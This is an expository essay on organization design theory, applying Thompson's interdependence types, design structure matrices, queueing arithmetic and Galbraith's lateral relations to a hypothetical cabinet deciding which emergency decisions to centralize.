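# When interdependent tasks call for centralized decisions

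## The question and the theory behind it

Organization design theory, a part of management studies and sociology, deals with how to divide work and decisions among people whose tasks affect one another. It took its modern form between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, largely through studies of industrial firms, though its theorists also had hospitals, schools and armies in mind. One of its oldest problems is how far to centralize, meaning which decisions one authority should make for everybody and which the people closest to the work should make themselves. This problem gets harder when several things go wrong at once.

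In a hypothetical country, a software fault takes down patient records in most hospitals on Monday. On Tuesday two power stations fail, and the grid operator can no longer meet evening demand. On Wednesday the public health agency confirms an outbreak of a severe respiratory disease in the second-largest city. On Friday the system that clears card payments and bank transfers stops working. The hospital service, the grid operator, the public health agency and the central bank are each in charge of one emergency, and each has its own staff and plans and a head who knows the field.

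The emergencies affect one another. Hospitals without records treat patients more slowly, just as the outbreak sends them more patients. Fuel dealers who cannot take payment stop delivering diesel to backup generators. The hospital service and the central bank want the same forty engineers who know how to rebuild a damaged computer system. The prime minister proposes a single emergency authority, and the cabinet has to settle which decisions to hand over to it. These could include who gets the engineers, which districts lose power and when, whether schools in the infected city close, in what order a hospital brings its wards back online, and when the payment system reopens. It would probably be wrong to hand over all of these decisions or none of them, though either would be an easy answer.

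### What the terms mean

Two tasks or decisions are interdependent when the result of one depends on how somebody carries out the other. Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey that draws on economics, computer science and organization theory. They point out that without interdependence there is therefore nothing to coordinate. If the outbreak and the payments failure had no effect on each other and shared no resources, a joint committee for the two would only take up people's time.

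A decision right is the recognized authority to settle a particular question, so that others have to act on the answer. It is narrower than influence. An epidemiologist may convince everyone that the schools should close, even though only the mayor has the right to close them.

Centralization means placing the right to decide for several units with one authority above them. It is a matter of degree, since the authority may decide outright, hold a veto, or step in only when two units disagree. It can also differ from decision to decision, so the question of whether the country's whole response is centralized usually has no clear answer. In *The Star Model*, a guide to his framework for designing organizations, Galbraith treats centralization as the vertical side of the distribution of power. He distinguishes it from the lateral side, where power moves to the department that deals directly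 with an issue. If the cabinet gives the public health agency the final say on hospital admissions during the outbreak, power moves laterally without giving the centre any more of it.

### Allocating, operating and setting rules

Ministers who call for central control may mean quite different arrangements, and much of the argument about centralization comes from confusing these arrangements with one another.

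Under central allocation, one authority divides shared resources among units that otherwise run their own operations. The emergency authority sends twenty-five engineers to the hospitals and fifteen to the central bank, and lets each body decide what its engineers repair first.

Under central control of operations, the authority directs the work itself. It decides the order in which wards come back online and which repair crew drives to which substation. This takes far more knowledge than allocation does, and that knowledge is out of date within hours.

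Central rule-setting in advance means that a central authority decides before a crisis what will happen during it. For example, a rule might put hospitals last on the list for power cuts, or require any organisation that disconnects a shared network to warn the others first. During the crisis, nobody at the centre needs to decide anything as long as the rule covers the case.

A country can have one of these without the others. Malone and Crowston list several ways to share out a scarce resource: first-come-first-served, an order of priority, budgets, a manager's decision, and bidding. Only the manager's decision needs somebody in charge to choose at the moment of conflict, and bidding can work with no central controller. James D. Thompson, an American professor of business and sociology whose 1967 book *Organizations in Action* supplies much of the theory in this field, likewise separated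 rules from command. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) reproduces the book's claims, including the claim that organizations put similar groups under common rules that cut across divisional lines, and add liaison posts between those groups and the rule-making body. The groups keep their own operations.

In practice the three arrangements are hard to keep separate. An authority that has to judge rival claims for engineers will ask each body how it plans to use them, and can fairly quickly move from asking to instructing. This is a reason for a cabinet to write down which arrangement it has chosen for each decision.

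### No structure is best everywhere

Early writers on management looked for rules that would hold in any organization. In *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1973) recalls their advice to plan ahead, write down policies, specialize, and limit each manager to about six direct reports. Perrow thought these rules simple-minded, but he granted that they worked. Growing firms had few models to copy beyond the railroads, the military, and the Catholic Church.

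Contingency theory grew out of evidence that universal rules of this kind fail. Its central claim is that performance depends on matching structure to task and environment, a match called "fit". Three studies did the most to establish the theory.

Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, and her team studied more than a hundred industrial firms in southeast England over about ten years, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations. She grouped firms by whether they made single items and small batches to order, made large batches or mass-produced goods, or ran continuous processes such as oil refining. According to extracts from her books in Wikiquote's *Joan Woodward*, the number of management levels rose with the complexity of the technology. A firm that built to order first convinced the customer that it could make the product and then developed it, whereas a mass producer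 developed the product first, then produced it, and marketed it last. Departments had to work together more or less closely depending on this order.

According to *Technology and organization* (2010), Woodward also found that firms organized to suit their production technology did better on a set of economic measures than firms that were not. She concluded that each technical situation had a most appropriate form of organization. Garrity (2026), in an encyclopedia entry on Woodward, notes that critics have called her work oversimplified and limited in scope. It is also hard to tell from a survey like hers whether the matching structure produced the success or whether success made it easier for firms to organize well.

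Woodward looked at production technology, while Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, looked at the rate of change in technology and markets, in electronics among other settings. They described two forms of management. In the mechanistic form, each post has precise duties, instructions run downward, and only the people at the top have a view of the whole. In the organic form, people keep redefining their tasks as they deal with one another, most communication runs sideways and consists of information and advice, and whoever knows most about the matter in hand takes the lead. The mechanistic form suits stable conditions, and the organic form suits changing conditions, where problems keep arising that belong to no existing post.

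Burns and Stalker's reasoning bears directly on the cabinet's choice. The more exactly managers define everyone's duties, the more those at the top have to know, because any duty they fail to foresee falls to nobody. That is tolerable when the task is fixed and the rules are long established, but otherwise problems get stuck at the boundaries between posts. Burns and Stalker quote a design engineer who compared the passing of blame between design and production to a game of tennis. They also reported that the organic form left many managers anxious about what others expected of them and longing for clearer instructions. The two forms are the ends of a scale, and a firm may use both at once. The beginning of administrative wisdom, they wrote, is the awareness that "there is no optimum type of management system".

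In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) extended the argument to departments within a firm, using cases from the American chemical, food and packaging industries. They argued that a single firm faces several environments at once. A research laboratory and a sales office deal with different kinds of uncertainty over different spans of time, and each does better with habits suited to its own work. Lawrence and Lorsch called such differences differentiation. Departments that differ more are harder to integrate, and they defined integration as "the process of achieving unity of effort among the various subsystems" (quoted in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, 2016). A firm in a fast-changing industry needs a good deal of both differentiation and integration. The invented country is in a similar position. Its grid operator works in seconds and minutes and its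 public health agency in days and weeks, so an emergency authority that made both work at the same pace would make at least one of them worse at its job.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow looked back on the school and summarized it as a rule of thumb that organizations with routine tasks should be centralized and those with nonroutine tasks decentralized. How well the school's claims about fit have held up in later tests is a separate question.

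### The puzzle

Perrow's rule of thumb concerns how predictable the work is and leaves open what to do about interdependence. Many people reason that if the grid operator's actions affect what the hospitals can do, somebody above both should decide for them, and that the case for centralizing grows with the strength of the link. Their reasoning has force, because the head of each body sees that body's results most clearly and may not notice, or care much about, the problems its decisions cause for the others.

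Thompson came close to the opposite conclusion. He distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Reciprocal interdependence, where each unit's output is the other's input and both must keep adjusting, is the most demanding. In the propositions that Nickols reproduces, organizations place reciprocally interdependent positions in a common group that is local and "conditionally autonomous". If the links extend beyond one group, organizations combine the groups involved into a larger one, again as local and autonomous as possible. They assign any remaining reciprocal interdependence to a task force or project group. Thompson expected centralization in a much less demanding case, where an organization can separate its core work from its dealings with the outside world in everything except scheduling. Galbraith, who started from the amount of information that people must process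 to do uncertain work, also gave an important role to lateral relations, in which units make joint decisions without going through a common superior.

This may not be better known partly because of how people read Thompson. Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, remark that most students know his book only through references to it, and that its typologies get more attention than its propositions. A contribution to Barbini and Masino (2017), *J.D. Thompson's Organizations in Action 50th anniversary*, partly supports this. Only 60 of 102 textbooks and theoretical works discussed Thompson, and their citations clustered on a few topics such as technology and interdependence. A reader who knows only the ranking of interdependence from weak to strong can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

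The propositions still require somebody with wider authority to draw the groups' boundaries and set the conditions of their autonomy. Thompson was also describing what organizations try to do when they act rationally, and he had in mind organizations that can rearrange their own posts. A country in the middle of a crisis cannot merge its hospital service with its grid operator, but it can form a small group of people from both and give them the right to settle the timing of power cuts around hospitals. That group will look like a central authority to a hospital manager and like delegation to the prime minister.

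Interdependence alone does not determine where a decision should be made, because strong links also vary in how predictable they are. The stages of an oil refinery depend heavily on one another, yet Woodward described process plants as closely programmed and tightly controlled, with foremen arranging work within limits the plant set. Engineers had done most of the coordinating before anyone came on shift. Reciprocal links between a hospital system and a failing grid are much less predictable, because what one side needs from the other changes by the hour and nobody could have specified it in advance.

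The cabinet should first map the links between decisions, then check whether the centre can handle the work that would come to it. Next it can consider the shared resources, such as the engineers and the diesel, and then the choices that must fit together, such as power cuts and hospital transfers. Last, it should allow for fast or unexpected events, since a fault that spreads within minutes may leave no time to consult anyone higher up.

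## Mapping which decisions depend on which

Some links between decisions can be managed with a rule that both sides know, while others require constant communication. The cabinet has to tell these apart before it can decide who should be in charge of what. Most people in the field still start from the classification in Thompson's *Organizations in Action*, which sorts links by how work moves between units.

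### Thompson's three types

Units have pooled interdependence when no work passes between them but they draw on or contribute to a common whole. Two hospitals in distant cities can go weeks without contact, but they still share a budget and a national blood supply, and if one fails badly, the whole hospital service suffers.

Interdependence is sequential when one unit's output is another's input and the second unit sends nothing back that the first needs. During the outbreak, a laboratory tests samples in the morning, and contact tracers work from its results in the afternoon. A delay at the laboratory holds up the tracers, but the laboratory can keep testing when the tracers fall behind.

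In a reciprocal link, each decision affects the other. Every power cut changes which wards the hospital service can run, and every change in the wards changes which districts the grid operator must spare from cuts.

Thompson wrote that the types "form a Guttman-type scale" (quoted in Barbini and Neri's chapter of Barbini and Masino's anniversary volume), meaning that each step includes the ones below it. Units with sequential links therefore also have pooled links, and units with reciprocal links have all three kinds. Even with frequent discussion, the hospital service and the grid operator still need common rules and a timetable.

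Thompson paired each type of interdependence with a method of coordination. Standardization means that each unit follows common rules on its own. Planning means deciding in advance who delivers what and when. Mutual adjustment means that people exchange information directly as they work. In the propositions Nickols reproduces, Thompson also expected organizations to judge a unit differently depending on which method it used.

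| Type | What passes between the units | Method | How the organization judges a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Nothing directly | Standardization | Does it keep to the rules? |
| Sequential | Output, in one direction | Planning | Does it meet its quota? |
| Reciprocal | Output, in both directions | Mutual adjustment | Do the units it works with have confidence in it? |

The last column can help the prime minister decide what to ask. If the hospital service and the grid operator must adjust to each other every hour, the prime minister will learn little from their separate totals of admissions and megawatts. It would be better to ask each whether it can rely on the other.

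The methods further down the table take more effort. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020), a review of 236 articles and several dozen books, notes that more complex interdependence requires more effort in communication and decision-making. Mutual adjustment quickly becomes hard to manage as a group grows. If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, five people make ten pairs, and twenty people make 190.

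The scheme has weak points. Perrow, in a 1976 review that Barbini and Neri quote, matched sequential and reciprocal interdependence to the familiar contrast between routine and nonroutine work, but admitted that he could not see where pooled interdependence belonged. Many textbooks attribute a theory of "task interdependence" to Thompson, but according to Barbini and Neri, he never used that phrase in the book. Raveendran and colleagues point out that he was writing about the workflows of whole branches, plants and operating units. Applying his types to single decisions, as the cabinet has to do, stretches them somewhat.

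### Grouping the most demanding links first

Thompson's rule for drawing boundaries follows from how much effort each kind of link takes to coordinate. Organizations keep this effort low by dealing first with the links that require the most, so they put reciprocally interdependent positions together in local groups. Where there are no reciprocal links, they put sequentially interdependent positions next to each other. They group positions by similarity only where there are no links of either kind, so that one set of rules can cover them all.

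Organizations follow the same order of priority one level up, where they combine groups into clusters. They first combine groups with reciprocal links, then those with sequential links, and finally those that are similar. They assign any remaining sequential links to a committee instead of a task force. Each level handles only the links that the level below could not. Thompson wanted the groups small and local because distance and the number of people involved hinder mutual adjustment more than any other method of coordination.

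Government departments mostly follow the last criterion in this order and group people by line of work, such as medicine or banking. This is sensible in ordinary times, when the people who most need common rules are those who do the same work. In the week of the four emergencies, however, the dependencies that require the most coordination are between departments.

The cabinet can deal with this without reorganizing the state. According to another of the propositions, organizations that do unique or custom work group specialists by specialty for what Thompson called housekeeping, and assign them to task forces for operations. An engineer, for example, can stay on the hospital service's payroll and spend the week working for a joint group.

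### Dependencies that the three types hide

Pooled interdependence is the lowest type on Thompson's scale, and Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, represent it as each unit having complete control over its own results. This fits two distant hospitals with enough blood in stock. It does not fit the forty engineers, since every engineer who goes to the central bank leaves one fewer for the hospitals. Pooled interdependence can therefore cause serious conflict, which a common rule of conduct will not end unless it also divides the engineers.

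Malone and Crowston avoid this difficulty by sorting dependencies by what makes one activity matter to another. They treat a shared resource as its own kind of dependency, which always requires some procedure for dividing the resource. They also split the relation between a producer and a user, which Thompson would call sequential, into three problems.

- **Prerequisite:** the producer must finish before the user can start, so somebody has to tell the user when the work is done.
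- **Transfer:** the product must reach the user, either just in time or from a stock held in between.
- **Usability:** the user must be able to work with what arrives. Producers can follow a standard, ask users what they want, or bring users into the design.

In a crisis, people tend to think of the first two and forget usability. The public health agency may send its infection figures on time every morning, but sorted by home address when the hospital service needs them sorted by hospital. Having the person who makes the table talk for half an hour with the person who reads it would probably help, whereas faster delivery would not.

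Malone and Crowston use the term "simultaneity constraint" for a requirement that activities happen at the same time, or that they not do so. For example, commercial banks all have to be connected when the payment system restarts, and a hospital cannot rebuild its records during a power cut. A timetable can often satisfy such constraints, even between organizations that otherwise have little to do with each other.

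Malone and Crowston also mention shared reputation. When two divisions of a company serve the same customer, what one does affects how the customer sees the other. If the hospital service and the public health agency give different advice about masks, people may stop believing either.

*Coordination*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry by Rice, Zackrison and Seibold, says that Crowston later added the case in which one resource depends on another. For example, the dealers have plenty of diesel but will not deliver it until they can take payment. An official who asks only which bodies work together would miss this link, because the hospital service and the central bank have no dealings over fuel.

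### What people want, know and have to predict

The links so far have been between tasks, regardless of who does them. Raveendran and colleagues call this task interdependence and adopt a strict definition, under which two tasks are interdependent if the value of performing each depends on whether somebody performs the other. The definition allows for dependence in one direction only. They also add two kinds of interdependence between people.

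Goal interdependence is the degree to which people's interests are aligned or compatible. It can exist between people whose tasks are not linked, and it need not match how the organization pays them. Raveendran and colleagues illustrate this with Adam Smith's pin factory, where one worker makes heads and another makes tails. Both may want to produce whole pins, even though each is paid by the piece for his own part.

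Victor and Blackburn give the example of a sales manager and a credit manager who both have to approve new orders. Both want to approve orders from reliable customers, but when a customer is doubtful, the sales manager wants to approve and the credit manager wants to refuse. The two managers depend on each other to the same extent in both cases, but they conflict only over the doubtful customer. Thompson had assumed that conflict rises in proportion to interdependence. If Victor and Blackburn are right, the cabinet has to ask separately how strongly two bodies depend on each other and whether they want the same thing.

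Knowledge interdependence exists when one person cannot do their work well without something that another knows. Thompson did not treat it as a separate type. Raveendran and colleagues think he included it in the reciprocal type, because mutual adjustment consists largely of sharing knowledge. The grid operator knows which substations are close to failing, and hospital managers know which backup generators have never run for more than an hour. Neither could write down in advance everything the other might need.

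Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012) argue in *Organization design* that interdependent agents may need no information processing between them. They distinguish interdependence between tasks from interdependence between agents, and use the term epistemic interdependence only for situations where one agent has to predict what another will do.

If the public health agency closes the schools, many nurses will have to stay at home with their children, so the hospital service depends heavily on the agency's decision. But if the agency announces its decision on Thursday and the hospital service draws up its rotas on Friday, the hospital service can plan around the decision without having to predict it.

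Now suppose the grid operator sets tonight's power cuts while the hospital service is choosing where to send patients. Each has to guess the other's choice, and a wrong guess puts patients in a hospital without power. The two links could be equally strong, but only the second gives the cabinet a reason to bring people together. But the cabinet can often remove the guessing by having one body decide before the other.

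### How crises reach one another

Organization theorists mostly had planned work in mind. A 2024 paper on global polycrisis by Michael Lawrence (not the Lawrence who worked with Lorsch), Thomas Homer-Dixon and co-authors more closely describes the links between emergencies. By polycrisis they mean crises in several global systems that have become causally entangled. In their account, a crisis starts when a fast-moving trigger meets slow-moving stresses and pushes a system out of its established equilibrium. They describe three pathways by which crises in different systems coincide.

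Common stresses act on several systems at once. In one country, for example, the hospitals and the central bank might both have put off replacing old software. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another, as when a payments failure stops fuel deliveries. With feedback between systems, the effects return to the system where they started. Power cuts close wards, patients crowd into the hospitals that still have power, and the grid operator then has to protect those districts and cut others for longer.

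Domino effects resemble sequential interdependence and feedback resembles reciprocal interdependence, but the polycrisis paper describes how events cause one another, while the cabinet has to divide up decisions. The difference is clearest with common stresses. A heat wave may raise both the demand for power and the number of patients, causing two emergencies in the same week, without either body's choices affecting the other's. Somebody should deal with the common cause, and the two bodies may compete for the same resources, but they don't need to decide jointly just because the emergencies happen at the same time.

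### The design structure matrix

Four decisions have twelve possible links between them, counting each direction separately, and ten decisions have ninety, which is too many to keep in mind. Donald Steward introduced the design structure matrix in 1981 to keep track of such links, and Steven Eppinger of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later developed it for planning the design of new products.

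The matrix is a square table that lists the same decisions in the same order down the side and across the top. Whoever fills it in goes row by row, marking the column of every other decision that the body making that row's decision needs to know before it can choose well. Some authors swap the rows and columns, so it is worth checking which convention someone else's matrix uses before reading it.

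The four decisions below come from the four emergencies. R stands for reciprocal, S for sequential and P for pooled, which here means that the decisions need the same engineers.

| Decision | Hospitals | Power cuts | Schools | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals:** which to restore first and send patients to | – | R | S | S, P |
| **Power cuts:** which districts, and when | R | – | | |
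| **Schools:** whether to close them in the infected city | | | – | |
| **Payments:** when to reopen the system | P | | | – |

The hospital service's row has the most entries. The service needs the timetable of power cuts because rebuilding a hospital's records takes many hours of steady power. It also needs to know about the schools, because they affect nurse staffing, and about the payment system, because that determines when diesel deliveries resume. The grid operator, in turn, needs to know which hospitals are taking patients.

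The empty cells rest on assumptions. The public health agency decides about schools from infection figures alone, and the payment centre has generators and a month's fuel. Children at home would use a little more electricity during the day, but the operator runs short in the evening.

The table includes only direct links. Reopening payments also affects the power cuts, because a hospital with diesel can keep running during a cut, but the operator learns this from the hospital service's plan, so the effect is indirect. Readers can find such effects by following the marks from one row to the next.

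The next step is to reorder the table so that as many marks as possible fall below the diagonal. A mark there means that a body needs a decision that comes earlier in the list. The analyst finds a decision whose row is empty, places it next in the new order, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. When every remaining row has a mark, some of the remaining decisions form a loop, and those belong together in a block.

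This procedure leaves out the P marks. The bank needs to know only how many engineers it will get, not which hospitals come first. Dividing the engineers is a fifth decision, and both bodies wait for it.

The schools row is empty, so the decision about schools comes first. The payments row has only a P, so the decision about payments comes next. The decisions about hospitals and power cuts depend on each other.

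| Decision | Schools | Payments | Hospitals | Power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | – | | | |
| Payments | | – | P | |
| Hospitals | S | S, P | – | **R** |
| Power cuts | | | **R** | – |

The cabinet can now use the matrix to see what each decision requires. The public health agency can decide about the schools alone, provided it does so early and tells the hospital service. The central bank can choose its own reopening date and publish it. Somebody has to divide the engineers before either the hospitals or the bank can make a firm plan. Only the choice of hospitals and the timetable of power cuts need to be decided together. The matrix doesn't show who should have the last word on those two.

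Raveendran and colleagues recommend the matrix for diagnosis and design, because a planner can try out other arrangements on it before moving anybody. It also shows how much can depend on a single fact. If the payment centre had no fuel for its generators, the bank would need the timetable of power cuts. The timetable depends on the hospitals, which depend on the bank for diesel, so the block would grow to three of the four decisions. If the public health agency tied the school closure to the number of free beds, schools would join the block too. A cabinet that wants a small joint group should check such facts first, and it may be able to break some of the links.

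### Where the mapping goes wrong

The most common mistake is to link topics instead of decisions. If the rows had been "health", "energy", "disease" and "money", officials could have filled all twelve cells, because every emergency affects every other in some way. For example, sick clerks stay away from the bank, and people without power gather in crowded shelters, where disease spreads. When every cell is full, the rows can't be put in order and they all form one block, which looks like proof that a single authority must run everything.

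Malone and Crowston recommend describing dependencies as relations between activities, even when they seem to be between things. For example, two parts of a product depend on each other only in that someone who redesigns one may have to redesign the other. For the cabinet, this means a cell stays empty unless the body in that row would choose differently if it learned that the other body had chosen differently.

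Officials also go wrong by counting marks without weighing them. Thompson's scale only ranks the types, so officials can't use it to answer a question that Victor and Blackburn repeat from two earlier researchers: "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?"

Victor and Blackburn therefore propose an index. For each unit, its manager estimates how much of the outcome depends on the unit's own choice (RC), how much on another unit's action whatever the first unit does (FC), and how much on matching the other's action (BC). The unit's dependence is then

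(FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²),

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence.

Suppose the hospital service puts a weight of 6 on its own choice of hospitals and 8 on matching that choice to the power cuts. Its dependence is 8²/(6² + 8²), or 0.64. If the grid operator puts 8 on its own choice and 2 on matching, its dependence is 2²/(8² + 2²), or about 0.06. Both cells contain an R, but the hospital service needs the operator far more than the operator needs it, so the operator may well stop coming to meetings.

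The index relies on managers' estimates, and a manager who wants more engineers has a reason to inflate them. It also leaves out how much is at stake, because the formula gives a proportion. A unit with nothing to decide for itself scores 1 even if the matter is trivial. The cabinet would do well to write next to each mark how many deaths or days of delay would follow if the other body got it wrong.

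The hardest links to find are those that the division of work creates. Suppose one office in the hospital service chooses where patients go and sends the ambulances, and the cabinet then hands patient transport to the army, which has more vehicles. Two bodies now share that work, and the reciprocal link between them appears in no earlier version of the matrix. Barbini and Neri note that Galbraith treated interdependence as something managers can change. They can also change it by accident, as in this example.

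Raveendran and colleagues describe a field study by Cohen in which the machine installed did not determine who depended on whom. Nine healthcare organizations installed identical DNA sequencing machines but divided the work around them differently. How they divided it depended more on the ideas of the people who used the machines than on the technology or on managers' decisions.

Raveendran and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which groups assembling a toy model let their earlier experience of working together shape how they divided the tasks, and divided them worse as a result. Four bodies with long-standing habits may do the same under pressure. People who have always dealt with each other will keep doing so, whether or not their decisions depend on each other this week.

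Rice and colleagues add that interdependencies can change during a project, and that some take so long to have an effect that it is hard to know what to coordinate. The cabinet should therefore treat the matrix as a draft and redraw it whenever a task moves from one body to another. The people who make each decision should fill in its row, since they are the first to notice when something they need has not arrived.

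## Checking whether the centre can handle the load

The cabinet now knows that the choice of hospitals and the timetable of power cuts must fit together, and that somebody has to allocate the engineers. Before handing all three decisions to the emergency authority, it would need to know how many decisions a day the authority can settle and how many will reach it. If too many reach it, some will be settled too late to be useful, such as a decision about Tuesday's power cuts that is made on Wednesday.

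### How uncertainty turns into work for the centre

The management scholar Jay Galbraith built his theory around this limit. His 1974 article *Organization design* explains why the uncertainty of a task affects the form of the organization that does it. He started from Herbert Simon's work on cognitive limits, which holds that people can process only so much information at once. Galbraith defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. As the gap widens, people have to find out and pass on more information while they work.

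His argument begins with rules. When people can foresee a situation, they can agree beforehand what each of them will do, so they don't need to talk when it happens. If a rule requires the grid operator to warn a hospital two hours before a power cut, a dispatcher sends the warning and a hospital technician tests the generator, and neither has to ask a superior.

Existing rules and plans cover only the cases people foresaw when writing them. Whoever meets any other case, called an exception, refers it upward to someone with authority over everyone involved. Suppose a hospital's generator fails during a scheduled power cut. The hospital cannot order the operator to restore power, and the operator does not know how many patients are on ventilators, so the question goes to the emergency authority. Referring exceptions upward works well while they are rare.

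When exceptions become frequent, managers can set targets for each unit and let it decide how to meet them. In Galbraith's example, a group designing an aircraft wing gets limits on weight, working hours and completion date, and specifications for the points where the wing joins the rest of the aircraft. As long as the group stays within these, it need not consult the other design groups. Similarly, the authority could tell the grid operator to cut evening demand by a tenth and to supply the hospitals that take infected patients for at least twenty hours a day. The operator would choose the districts itself and refer a case upward only if it could not meet both targets.

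Organizations that add targets also keep their rules and hierarchy. Some exceptions remain, and their number grows with uncertainty. Suppose the four bodies together make 800 decisions a day that affect one another, and rules and targets settle 99 percent of them. The other eight go to the authority. If the outbreak takes an unexpected turn and the share settled falls to 98.75 percent, ten a day go to the authority. Hardly anyone in the field would notice the change, but it increases the authority's load by a quarter. At some rate of exceptions, the people at the top can no longer keep up.

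### The arithmetic of overload

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an idea of how suddenly this happens. Let *a* be the average number of decisions that arrive in a day, and *s* the average number that the centre can settle in a day when it has enough work. If *a* is smaller than *s*, the average time from a decision's arrival to its settlement, in days, is

1/(s − a).

For a centre that can settle 10 decisions a day, this gives the following results.

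| Arrivals per day | Share of time the centre is busy | Average time per decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | one day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | two days | 19 |
| more than 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Each decision takes a tenth of a day of work on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. People wait because questions arrive unevenly. The centre may be idle on a quiet morning, but it cannot save those hours for the afternoon, when five questions arrive together. Clusters like this pile up when the centre has too little spare capacity to clear one before the next arrives. Even at exactly 10 arrivals a day, which equals the centre's average capacity, the average wait never stabilizes because the centre cannot recover its idle hours.

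The formula assumes that decisions arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the time each decision takes varies randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). A single decision-maker handles them one at a time, without picking out the quick ones, and none are withdrawn. The results are long-run averages, so they do not describe the first few hours of operation.

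Waits in real emergencies can be shorter or longer than these assumptions imply. If every decision took exactly a tenth of a day, the average time from arrival to decision at 9 arrivals a day would fall from one day to 0.55. But one failure usually raises many questions at once, which makes waits longer. A centre that settles 10 decisions a day and receives 8 can reduce a backlog by only 2 a day, so if 30 extra questions arrive on Monday morning, it will need about fifteen days to catch up.

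Slow answers can also create more work. A hospital manager who has waited a day for a decision calls to ask about it, and by then the facts may have changed enough that someone has to prepare the case again. Longer delays therefore send more work to the centre, which lengthens the delays further.

The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the exact numbers. At 8 decisions a day the centre is idle a fifth of the time, but going to 9.5 would quadruple the time every decision takes, including the ones it handled comfortably before. A prime minister who sees the idle time may overestimate how much more the centre can take on.

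In the formula, the average depends only on the gap between *s* and *a*. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the cabinet can bring the average back to half a day by keeping 1.5 decisions a day away from the centre, or by enabling the centre to settle 1.5 more.

### Galbraith's four remedies

Galbraith proposed four remedies for this gap. Slack and self-contained units reduce the number of questions that someone higher up has to answer, while vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the number that the organization can answer.

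Slack is spare time, stock, money or capacity that keeps a disturbance in one place from reaching another. A hospital with five days of diesel can get through a six-hour power cut without asking anyone for help. Keeping slack means leaving some resources unused, such as fuel in tanks and empty beds. During a crisis, it is usually too late to build up stocks, but the cabinet can still create slack by accepting lower performance. For example, it can postpone routine operations or promise that payments will resume on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

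Galbraith warned that if an organization adopts none of the remedies, it will get slack anyway, as missed deadlines and overspent budgets. A cabinet that ignores the overload therefore accepts worse results without choosing which areas will suffer.

A self-contained unit has everything it needs to produce its own output. If each of the four bodies had its own engineers, trucks and fuel, nobody would have to ask the authority who gets an engineer today. But this duplicates resources, because four separate teams usually need more people than one pooled team. It also wastes specialized skills. If only two of the forty engineers know the software that holds the patient records, some units will have to give specialist work to generalists.

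A vertical information system brings decision-makers information faster and better organized. It can consist of a shared database, more frequent planning, or assistants who sort the cases and prepare the options. AI may change how many cases these assistants can handle. A centre that revises its plans every six hours instead of once a day will deal with many problems in the next plan before anyone has to refer them upward. The organization pays for the staff and machines, and people in the field spend time supplying the data.

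*A Proposed Integration Among Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel) distinguishes uncertainty from equivocality, in which people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways. Managers reduce uncertainty by acquiring and processing more data, but to reduce equivocality they need a shared interpretation, which they reach through "rich" media such as face-to-face conversation. For example, a database can show how many beds are free. But if a ward has free beds and no patient records, the hospital service may call it open while the public health agency calls it closed, and hourly reports would not settle the disagreement.

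Lateral relations move the decision to where the information already is by having the units decide jointly. They take managers' time and require people who can settle matters with colleagues they can't command.

### From direct contact to a matrix

Galbraith ranked lateral relations from least to most demanding. An organization should move up the ranking only as far as its uncertainty requires. The examples below apply his ranking to the four emergencies.

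| Form | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | The operator's shift manager phones the hospital service's duty manager. | A few minutes for two people |
| Liaison role | A hospital official sits in the grid control room and handles all messages between the two bodies. | One full-time post |
| Task force | People from three bodies meet daily until diesel deliveries resume, then return to their jobs. | Several people's time for a limited period |
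| Team | A standing group deals with problems of hospital power whenever they come up. | Regular meetings for as long as the group exists |
| Integrating role | A coordinator leads the group but has no authority over its members' staff. | A senior post that needs a persuasive person |
| Managerial linking role | The coordinator also has some formal power, such as approving each body's plan for its engineers. | Disputes over the limits of that power |
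| Matrix | The manager of hospital power reports to the heads of both the hospital service and the grid operator. | Two superiors who may give conflicting instructions |

Direct contact takes so little effort that the emergency authority should rarely be the first to hear of a problem between two bodies. But two managers talking directly can solve a problem only if both accept the solution. Further up the ladder, the organization uses more resources to provide somebody who can keep the discussion going or, eventually, force a conclusion.

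Lateral relations can also become overloaded and delay decisions. If a task force meets every morning, a question that comes up at noon waits until the next day. A liaison officer whom many people consult can become as much of a bottleneck as a minister.

In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, Tushman and Nadler (1978) turned these ideas into a more general account of fit, which they called congruence. A unit's task, surroundings and links to other units determine how much information it needs to process. Its structure and methods of coordination determine how much it can process, and it performs best when the two match. People decide late or without important facts when the unit has too little capacity, and when it has too much, they spend time on meetings and reports about matters that a rule could have settled.

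Tushman and Nadler proposed using the match to find a set of feasible structures from which the organization can choose, not a single best one. For the hospitals and the power cuts, the cabinet could probably do equally well with a liaison officer in the control room or a small task force that meets several times a day. A task force on the school closure would be excessive, since the hospital service only needs to hear the decision in time.

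Need and capacity have no common unit, so a manager cannot subtract one from the other. It is also easy to blame a failure on low capacity, whatever actually went wrong. The queue formula avoids this problem for a single centre that counts its decisions, but it treats every decision as equally important.

### Loosening the links

Slack and self-contained units also weaken the dependence between units. The cabinet can take this further and reduce that dependence instead of centralizing, because two bodies that affect each other less have fewer decisions to coordinate.

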